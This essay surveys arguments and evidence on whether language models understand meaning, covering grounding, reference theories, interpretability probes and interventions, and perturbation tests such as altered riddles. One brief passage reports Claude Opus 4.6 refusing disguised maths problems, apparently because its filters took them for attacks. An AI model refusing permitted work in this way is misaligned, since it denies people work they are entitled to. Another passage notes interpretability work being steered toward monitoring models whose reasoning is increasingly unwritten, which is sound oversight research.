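Harnad's definition of a symbol system excludes neural networks because their connections do not recombine according to a formal grammar. He suggested networks as the mechanism that could link names to perceptions, but those networks would learn from sensory input, which a model trained only on text does not receive. Such a model starts out much like the learner with no first language, though it is trained on far more text than a dictionary contains.

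One reply is to train models on more than text, as developers now do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term "large language model" can now include systems that process images, computer code and commands to tools. Harnad's behavioural test for grounding is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A model that tells horses from mules in photographs passes a small part of this test. Harnad wanted the test to cover the full range of human abilities, and conceded that even passing it would not guarantee subjective meaning.

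Cameras also help more with some words than with others. Nobody can see another person's headache, so a doctor who has never had a migraine has to learn about the pain largely from what patients tell her.

Another reply is that grasping meaning requires neither images nor a body. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière (2025) that an internal state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, because otherwise the state could not be wrong. Predicting the next token does not obviously give a network's states any function concerning the world outside text. Training on human preferences might, because it favours states that contribute to accurate answers. The weakness of this argument is that raters reward what they believe to be accurate. But their judgments still give the network a fallible connection to the facts, much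 as examiners' judgments do for medical students.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) uses a thought experiment to make an argument specifically about language models. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker, B, will reply to the other, A. One day the octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

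The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus can get by with a compliment. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't send a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

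M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and each member of M pairs an expression with an intent. The intents usually concern something outside language, such as a bear. Training text contains members of E but never the pairs, so, they argue, a model trained on text cannot learn M, however much text it is given.

The octopus story's prediction about behaviour has held up less well than the claim about principle, which rests on the definition of meaning. The octopus overheard only two people, while a language model trains on trillions of words, including many about bears, and current chatbots can readily suggest how to use a stick against one. Bender and Koller can reply that the model relies on people who knew what bears are. That may be true, but it also means that a system could give useful advice in an emergency without grasping meaning, which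 the bear example was meant to rule out.

Several philosophers reject the claim that a system trained only on text cannot, in principle, grasp what words mean, because they hold a different theory of how words refer. On Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's theory, people can refer to Napoleon because a chain of uses leads back to his naming, and they need very little knowledge to join the chain. A patient who knows only that lupus is "some disease" can still ask about it. One who thinks lupus is contagious is wrong about lupus, which would be impossible if his word referred to nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, conclude that a model's words could refer in the same way, provided the model counts as a member of the community whose text it learned from.

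Kripke also required that a new speaker intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Among the philosophers Millière and Buckner discuss, Koch (2025) thinks a model's design can substitute for this intention, since developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the condition, arguing that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare models to cultural technologies such as books, whose words have meaning because people wrote them.

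The comparison with books fails when a model coins a name, for example for part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters. No earlier writer used that name, so the model can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have the intention needed to refer, if crediting it with beliefs and intentions best explains what it does.

Inherited reference is a good answer to the charge that a chatbot's words are meaningless, but it does not show that the chatbot understands them. A leaflet about lupus refers to lupus without understanding anything, and a patient who refers to lupus by name may understand very little about it. Borg (2025), another of the philosophers in Millière and Buckner's survey, accepts this limit, holding that a model's sentences have ordinary meanings but that the model has no conscious understanding.

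Another reply does not rely on reference. Conceptual role theories, which are close to the idea that meaning is use, hold that a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words and the inferences it takes part in. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is no object to point at. Text contains a great deal of evidence about how people connect such concepts, so a model could learn those connections from text alone. According to Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, Christopher Manning (2022) similarly treats meaning as a network of connections and understanding as a matter of degree, and credits language models with an incomplete but real form of it.

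Millière and Buckner list several difficulties with this approach. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, changing one belief could change the meaning of everything. Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory, also thought a word's role should extend from perception to action, which a text-only model lacks. It is also unclear whether statistical connections amount to inferences, because only an inference can be correct or incorrect. This last objection seems the most serious for a chatbot. "Blood thinner" and "bleeding" occur together in many texts, but a speaker who understands them also knows that blood thinners increase the risk of bleeding, not the reverse.

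### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper concerns the costs and harms of large models, but they also argue that these models do not understand language. Their first premise, shared with the octopus argument, is that the training data contain only form. Their second is that people who talk to each other have something they want to convey, rely on common ground, and keep track of what the other person thinks, while a language model does none of this. They conclude that any coherence in the model's text comes from the reader. They say the model stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

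They give an example of how readily people find an intention in fluent text. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and translation software rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police mistook the software's words for his and arrested him. The case shows that readers can see an intention in a fluent sentence when nobody had that intention, though it does not show that software could never have one.

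The paper's argument about training was that the data had never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This was a reasonable description of GPT-3 in 2021. Since then, developers have trained models on people's reactions to their replies, as in the InstructGPT procedure, so the data now include some information about what listeners think of those replies. This does not necessarily give a model an intention to convey anything, but it weakens the inference from the training data that it has none. The paper also denies that generated text reflects any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, which is a claim about what training has produced inside the network.

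In a more recent argument against the idea that language models grasp meaning, Titus (2024), whom Millière and Buckner cite, argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a chatbot answered is also justified in saying that it has them.

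Searle objected to this style of argument in 1980, pointing out that people also say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and nobody concludes that doors have knowledge. Cappelen and Dever need to show that the chatbot literally "answered", and the fact that people say it did is not enough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022), quoted by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, would put the burden of proof on the other side. He proposes that people stop talking about "fake understanding" until someone can explain how to distinguish it from real understanding.

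### The machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block had already imagined the extreme case of parroting, a machine with a stored reply to everything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he set out to refute the view that intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour, and he began by giving that view its best formulation. The Turing test relies on human judges, who may be gullible or prejudiced, so he removed the judges and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody actually makes.

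Block's machine has this capacity. It contains a gigantic list of possible conversations, and at each turn it finds the conversation so far and returns the reply stored with it. The replies are sensible because intelligent people chose them in advance. The machine only searches a list, so it is not intelligent, but no question could reveal this. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

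He did not require the processing to be human. If Martians talked, traded and wrote journal articles as people do, but their minds worked on different principles, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The look-up machine fails because it does so little processing, and a network's difference from a brain is not by itself a reason to deny that the network understands.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but thinks that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its processing. Even if Block is right, he shows only that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Such behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.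 Most of those messages are nonsense, but even with only ten sensible choices for each token, a conversation of 100 tokens could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

A network with a trillion weights is too small to store such a list. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word, can memorise only a limited amount, and produce text found nowhere in their training data. Language models are therefore not look-up machines. A more careful sceptic will say that they fill in the gaps between memorised examples and fail on problems very different from those examples. Block's argument doesn't settle whether this is true, because his machine never has to handle a new case.

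### From the training objective to the trained model

A language model's training objective doesn't show whether the model grasps what words mean. Sceptics often argue that language models learn to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all they do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which serves purposes other than predicting text, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A medical student who studies only to pass her exams may learn medicine, or she may pass by cramming old papers. To find out which, someone has to examine what she learned, and the same applies to a language model.

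Networks trained only to predict text have learned to translate and to solve mathematical problems. The training data makes some of these abilities less mysterious. For example, a model trained on thousands of chess games can be expected to produce plausible moves. But this explanation came after the fact, and nobody could reliably have predicted the full list of abilities from the training objective.

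People commit the fallacy when they call chatbots "just autocomplete" and think that this settles the question. Some arguments from training avoid it. Millière and Buckner accept that a network's architecture can make it provably unable to perform some computations, and that the training data may limit what it can learn. Bender and Koller argue from what the data leave out, which is a legitimate kind of argument, though it depends on their definition of meaning. Searle's argument doesn't rely on a training objective.

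### What evidence could settle

No discovery about a trained model could refute Searle's central premise. Whatever computation researchers found in a network, he could imagine a person carrying it out with pencil and paper and understanding nothing. People usually reject the premise because they already hold another view of the mind, such as functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do, not what they are made of. Defining meaning as a relation to communicative intents is also a prior commitment, as is claiming that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do. Experiments might provide evidence about whether a model has intentions, but not about whether reference requires them.

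Whether a model has learned from text alone is a factual question, and many current models have not. Harnad's requirement that symbols connect to perception comes from a theory, but anyone who accepts it can apply his accompanying test to any system with a camera.

Researchers can test whether a model draws the right inferences from a word across many differently worded cases, but experiments can't show whether such a pattern is enough for meaning, as conceptual role theories claim. Titus's claim about the best explanation of a model's behaviour is easier to test, because researchers can compare it with other explanations of the same behaviour. The stochastic parrots paper's claim that there is no model of the world behind the text is also easier to test, because researchers can read and alter the activity inside a network.

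## Do the models represent the world their text describes?

The stochastic parrots paper of 2021 denied that a language model's text is based on any model of the world. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can now test this claim for particular parts of the world. They usually define a world model as an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. A representation can meet the first condition without the second, just as a metro map preserves the order of the stations even if a passenger never looks at it. Researchers therefore need different experiments to find a representation inside a network and to establish whether the network uses it.

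### Reading a network and changing it

A network should continue the words "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". To do so, it has to retain the information that "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain how researchers establish that a network represents something.

At each layer, the network holds a vector h of several thousand numbers for each token. Researchers collect these vectors for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A typical probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and classifies the subject as plural if the total is above zero:

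w · h + b > 0

If the probe also does well on new sentences, the vectors carry information about whether the subject is plural. But the network may not use that information. An expert might tell a patient's age from her handwriting, but the patient doesn't use her age to write.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the activity while the network runs and seeing whether the output follows. They can erase the information, or push the vector in a direction v that separates plural from singular:

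h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. Lasri and colleagues (2022, cited by Millière and Buckner) erased the information about grammatical number and found that the network became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A careful experimenter also pushes in random directions as a control, because a strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a network.

Interventions can also show that a representation is mistaken. Suppose the network writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural", and changing the activity to "singular" corrects the verb, the network probably represented the subject as plural. If the probe reads "singular", the error probably arose between the representation and the output. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a woman with a brain haemorrhage to rest may have represented her condition wrongly, or represented it correctly but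 given advice that didn't reflect it.

### A board game and a street map

Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, became the standard examples for opposite sides of the debate. Both examined networks trained on a single kind of sequence.

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT on transcripts of the board game Othello. A transcript lists only the squares on which the players placed their discs. Each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs, so a reader has to work out the current state of the board to know which moves are legal. According to Millière and Buckner, later researchers used linear probes like the one above to read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they altered the activity to change the represented state of a square, the network's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. The network therefore represented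 the board and used that representation to choose its moves.

Later work, however, suggests that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single, consistent procedure. These heuristics are local rules that sometimes conflict, but their combined result is usually right. There is also no evidence that the model uses its board to play out future moves and choose the best.

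The other network learned from taxi routes. Chen and colleagues report that it predicted routes well, but that its predictions implied a street map with impossible configurations of streets. This does not contradict the Othello result, because Chen and colleagues inferred the map from sequences of predictions, whereas the Othello researchers read and altered internal activity. A network can use a representation that is accurate in most places but incoherent as a whole. The false streets cause errors only when a route depends on them, which may be why good performance on ordinary trips did not reveal them. A medical model with a similar defect might do well on common cases and fail when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions.

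### Tracing an answer in a commercial model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their employer, Anthropic, had released this small commercial model in October 2024. Its neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. For each prompt they studied, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, and drew the main contributions as a graph. The substitute is imperfect, so each graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers tested by intervening on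 that model.

The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first and then the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-city features activated features that favour the word "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed the two steps also contributed to the answer.

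When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They then replaced the Texas activity with California activity taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain that answer. The model had an internal representation of Texas and used it to find the capital.

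The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. Some of its representations are therefore tied to a concept rather than to the words of one language. But the replacement worked only when the researchers activated the features at several times their natural strength, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

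The researchers also traced why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one he had not written. Features that favour declining to answer are active by default in this model, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of the familiarity features, although the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. By Millière and Buckner's test, this looks like a misrepresentation, since the internal state marked the answer as available when it was not. A similar mistake might occur if a patient asked about an obscure aspect of a well-known disease, though the study did not test this.

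### Inside a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked the model which one other symptom to ask her about, and it answered "visual disturbances". This is a sensible choice because the woman may have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision.

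The word "pre-eclampsia" did not appear in the prompt, but features that normally respond to it became active. The pregnancy contributed most to this, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, became active too. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the disease, including visual problems and protein in the urine, which were the model's two most likely answers. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The question the model chose therefore depended on its representation of a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned.

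Another of their patients resembles the woman with the sudden headache. She is 35, and her headache began at the gym and is much worse than usual. The model proposed asking about a stiff neck. Headache features had activated features for subarachnoid haemorrhage, which made the word "neck" more likely. Features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely. Lindsey and colleagues describe no intervention for this case, so the evidence is weaker than in the pre-eclampsia case.

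In a third case, a man had been short of breath for a month and had swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from an acute blockage of the heart's arteries. But the model's features for a blockage received little input from any symptom he had reported, and the researchers could not tell whether it had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. They found that the model often followed logical steps but also relied on many heuristics, some less clinically sound. They warn that these textbook cases are not grounds for trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

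*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with public weights on thousands of discharge summaries from real hospital patients. Professional coders had assigned each summary a diagnosis code, and the researchers grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They then looked for single features in the models that distinguished one chapter from the rest. They scored each feature by its AUC, the probability that it is more active for a random summary from the chapter than for a random summary from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The best features reached 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other.

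These features responded to more than the names of diseases. Of the ten best features for each chapter, only two or three were active when the researchers entered just a diagnosis instead of a full summary, and on average fewer than one was active for summaries from a neighbouring chapter. Strengthening the activity for a chapter also changed the models' answers. In a simulation of realistic use, this added one or two correct diagnoses per hundred cases in one family of models.

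This is good evidence that models represent broad kinds of illness, but a chapter is much coarser than a diagnosis. Bleeding around the brain is in the same chapter as varicose veins. Doctors also write discharge summaries after investigating the patient and usually state what they found, so the kind of illness is often stated in the text, whereas in the pre-eclampsia case the model had to infer the disease.

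A representation can also influence an answer when it shouldn't. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Ahsan and colleagues (2025), who located information about a patient's gender in a medical model. When they altered it, the model's descriptions of patients and its clinical predictions changed. Information about race was more spread out and harder to alter. Gender is medically relevant to some diagnoses, but its influence on others may be a bias, and researchers can't tell which it is just by altering the information.

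### What a probe may really detect

In June 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues published a warning about probes, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Other researchers had used probes to argue that language models have distinct internal states for deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction draws out what must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions of each kind, with its reasoning mode switched off, and trained probes on its activity. At one layer, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

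But each kind of question came from a different test, with its own style and vocabulary. The abduction questions offered two answers and the others four. A probe trained to identify the test was also right 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the information that could be predicted from the test, the number of options, and the length of the response, accuracy at identifying the kind of question fell to 33.5%, about chance for three categories.

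This shows that the perfect score was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, though the model may still have them. Every deduction question came from the same test, so removing all information about the test would also remove any information about deduction. More direct evidence came from an intervention, in which pushing the model's activity from one supposed kind of reasoning towards another had no clearly greater effect than pushing it in random directions. About a quarter of the random pushes did at least as well. A better test would use all three kinds of question in the same format and from the same source.

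Probes for truth have similar problems. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), whom Millière and Buckner cite, found that probes trained to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned something that merely tended to accompany truth in the training examples.

The same kind of problem affects an important medical result. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, recognised only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%). Yet a probe of its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but fails to act on it.

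That conclusion is too strong. One physician wrote half the cases for the study, and the other half came from real messages. The written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would therefore have an AUC of about 0.83. This doesn't explain the whole result, but it makes the probe's score hard to interpret. The comparison with 45% is also misleading, because an AUC measures how well cases are ranked, while the share of hazards a model reports depends on its threshold for giving a warning.

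The most successful intervention pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern found in cases where it had recognised the hazard. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Another method identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed no answers. The information about hazards may play little part in the model's answers, or the tools may be too crude to change how the model uses it. Either way, finding that information inside a model does not guarantee that the model will warn the patient.

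Results from one model also may not hold for another. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) studied arithmetic problems that small models solved correctly but got wrong after a harmless change, such as writing "$5" as "5 dollars". For 60 such failures in each model, the researchers copied the model's internal activity from the successful to the failed attempt, one layer at a time. This repaired 43 of the 60 failures in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5. The three models are similar in size and made similar mistakes, but the mistakes evidently arose in different ways.

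### From complete explanation to monitoring

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, their graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also left the attention mechanism out of their substitute network and used the original model's without explaining it.

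Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. As of December 2026, the team puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so reading their chains of thought may reveal less. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate why a model has misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

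Tools for reading a model's activity are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words for the concepts it represents. The lens does this by averaging how small changes in that activity would affect the output. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used, though they present the work as preliminary. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports that the company Goodfire found individual neurons easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, and that most served one recognisable purpose. It is unclear whether this holds for commercial models whose designs are secret.

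### Which claims the evidence supports

The interventions refute the general claim that language models produce text without any model of the world, at least if a world model is a representation that preserves some structure and affects behaviour. They also support some limited claims of understanding on a model-based account. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, Claude 3.5 Haiku has some conceptual understanding of pre-eclampsia, because varied clinical findings activate the same representation even when the word is absent from the text. In that one case, it also represented a fact about the patient, her probable diagnosis.

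There is less evidence that any of these models represent the principles that connect such facts. In the pre-eclampsia graph, certain findings activate the model's representation of the disease, which then activates its representations of other signs. A model could learn these links from the findings, disease and signs occurring together. To test for a principle, researchers could change the representation of one cause and see whether the representations of its effects change as they should. For the woman with the headache, strengthening the representation of a blood thinner should make the model represent a bleed as more likely, but strengthening the representation of a bleed should not make it represent her as taking a blood thinner. None of the medical studies above included such a test.

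None of them examined a moral conflict either, or what a particular patient would have wanted. Probes for these would be harder to build because probes need labelled examples. Hospital coders can label thousands of summaries by type of disease, but ethicists may disagree about which consideration should decide whether a ventilator stays on, so a probe trained on their labels might detect only their opinions. Nobody can supply the label for a patient who can no longer speak and never said what she wanted.

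## Do the models reason, or repeat the patterns of familiar problems?

A model can represent a haemorrhage internally and still answer a question about one by repeating the usual reply to similar questions. Researchers can check for this by changing the question and comparing the answers, without looking inside the network.

### How a perturbation test works

A perturbation test changes a problem slightly to see whether the answer changes exactly when it should. If the woman with the sudden headache writes instead that the pain built up slowly over three days, the advice should become less urgent. The advice should stay the same if she only moves her question before her symptoms.

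A model can get the changed problem wrong for several reasons. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that if researchers replace the numbers in a problem, the model may only have made an arithmetic mistake, and if they make the problem more complex, it may have become too hard. The changed version should therefore be no harder than the original, and the best way to check this is to have people try both. Researchers have applied the method to riddles, mathematics, everyday situations, medical exam questions and ethics cases.

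### Riddles without the trick

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle, but the riddle still ends with the question of how this is possible. Paying attention to the days gives the plain answer that Monday follows Sunday, but someone who only recognises the riddle may look for a trick.

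The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, requesting one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. Graders accepted any answer that logically worked, for instance that the cowboy arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left later that morning.

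| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The models and people tended to make opposite mistakes. Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, while 57.6% of people's wrong answers to real riddles came from taking them too literally.

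Fascendini and colleagues then checked whether the models had memorised the original riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue the text exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, which they could hardly have done without having seen them before. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's recall of a riddle raised its odds of solving the original by 43% and lowered its odds of solving the altered version by 24%.

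This is good evidence that the models often recalled an answer when they should have worked one out. But a model that had memorised a riddle did not always repeat the original solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered versions correctly.

An important limit of the study is that no model ran in thinking mode, writing out a chain of thought before answering, so the results apply only to quick answers. A model that first wrote down the days might have noticed that there was nothing to explain. The question "How is this possible?" also suggests a puzzle, though people who read the same words were right four times out of five.

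### The same problem in disguise

Golikov and colleagues tested models that did write out their reasoning. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, alternated the words of two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag across several rows. In nearly every case they told the model how to undo the disguise, which a person could do slowly with pen and paper.

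GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Smaller models with public weights lost much more, averaging 47% for a Qwen3 model and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Its safety filters had perhaps flagged the scrambled text as an attack. If the researchers had counted only right and wrong answers, they might have mistaken these refusals for poor reasoning.

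GPT-5.4 did badly on riddles with the trick removed but very well on disguised mathematics. Time to think may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also measure different things. The AIME problems and their answers have been public for some time, so a model that decoded enough of the text to recognise a problem could in principle have recalled its answer. The results on the disguised problems show that the best models do not depend on a problem's usual layout, but they don't rule out recall. The altered riddles are better for ruling it out, because the remembered answer is usually wrong.

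### Explaining a concept and using it

Teachers often test understanding by asking for a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is justified for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus, so a correct definition rules this mistake out. They call a question a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer it correctly. If language models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, a model can answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

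The Potemkin rate measures how often it happens:

Potemkin rate = wrong answers about using a concept / all answers about using it

The count includes only concepts the model defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, the researchers double the result, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They correctly defined 94.2% of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The Potemkin rate measures how often models fail to apply a concept they have defined correctly. It was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The rate for recognising examples is doubled so that random guessing scores 1, so 0.55 means that the models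 misclassified about 27% of the examples.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in this scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme, then correctly judged that they did not. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human misunderstanding could produce this combination of answers.

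That may be true of rhyme, but they did not give the whole test to people. A person's correct definition of a concept is evidence that she can use it, but plenty of students can define a term without being able to apply it. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number.

The models are also old, and only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model. Its rates were 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52, so longer reasoning did not obviously help. But a related test found that some models were far more consistent than others, even in 2025. The researchers asked each model to produce an example of a concept and later to judge its own example. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency was 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

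### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known sceptical result of that year came from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing length. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models solved the short versions, but beyond a certain length their accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

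Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The test required models to write out every move, so long solutions reached the output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the moves for a large tower, models could write it.

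These objections show that writing out a thousand moves without a mistake is a different ability from knowing how to solve the puzzle. They don't explain why one model failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves when it could complete a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. The dispute is about models that are now several generations old, and it has less bearing on current models than results on problems that nobody had solved before.

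### A problem nobody had solved

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

A straight row of n points, spaced one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid gives more, especially with the right spacing. In a large grid with spacing 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those twelve neighbours at distance 1. Larger grids allow distances with still more neighbours. Erdős showed that this method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant.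 The exponent is above 1 but approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

The model proved that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, so the exponent does not approach 1 as these sets grow.

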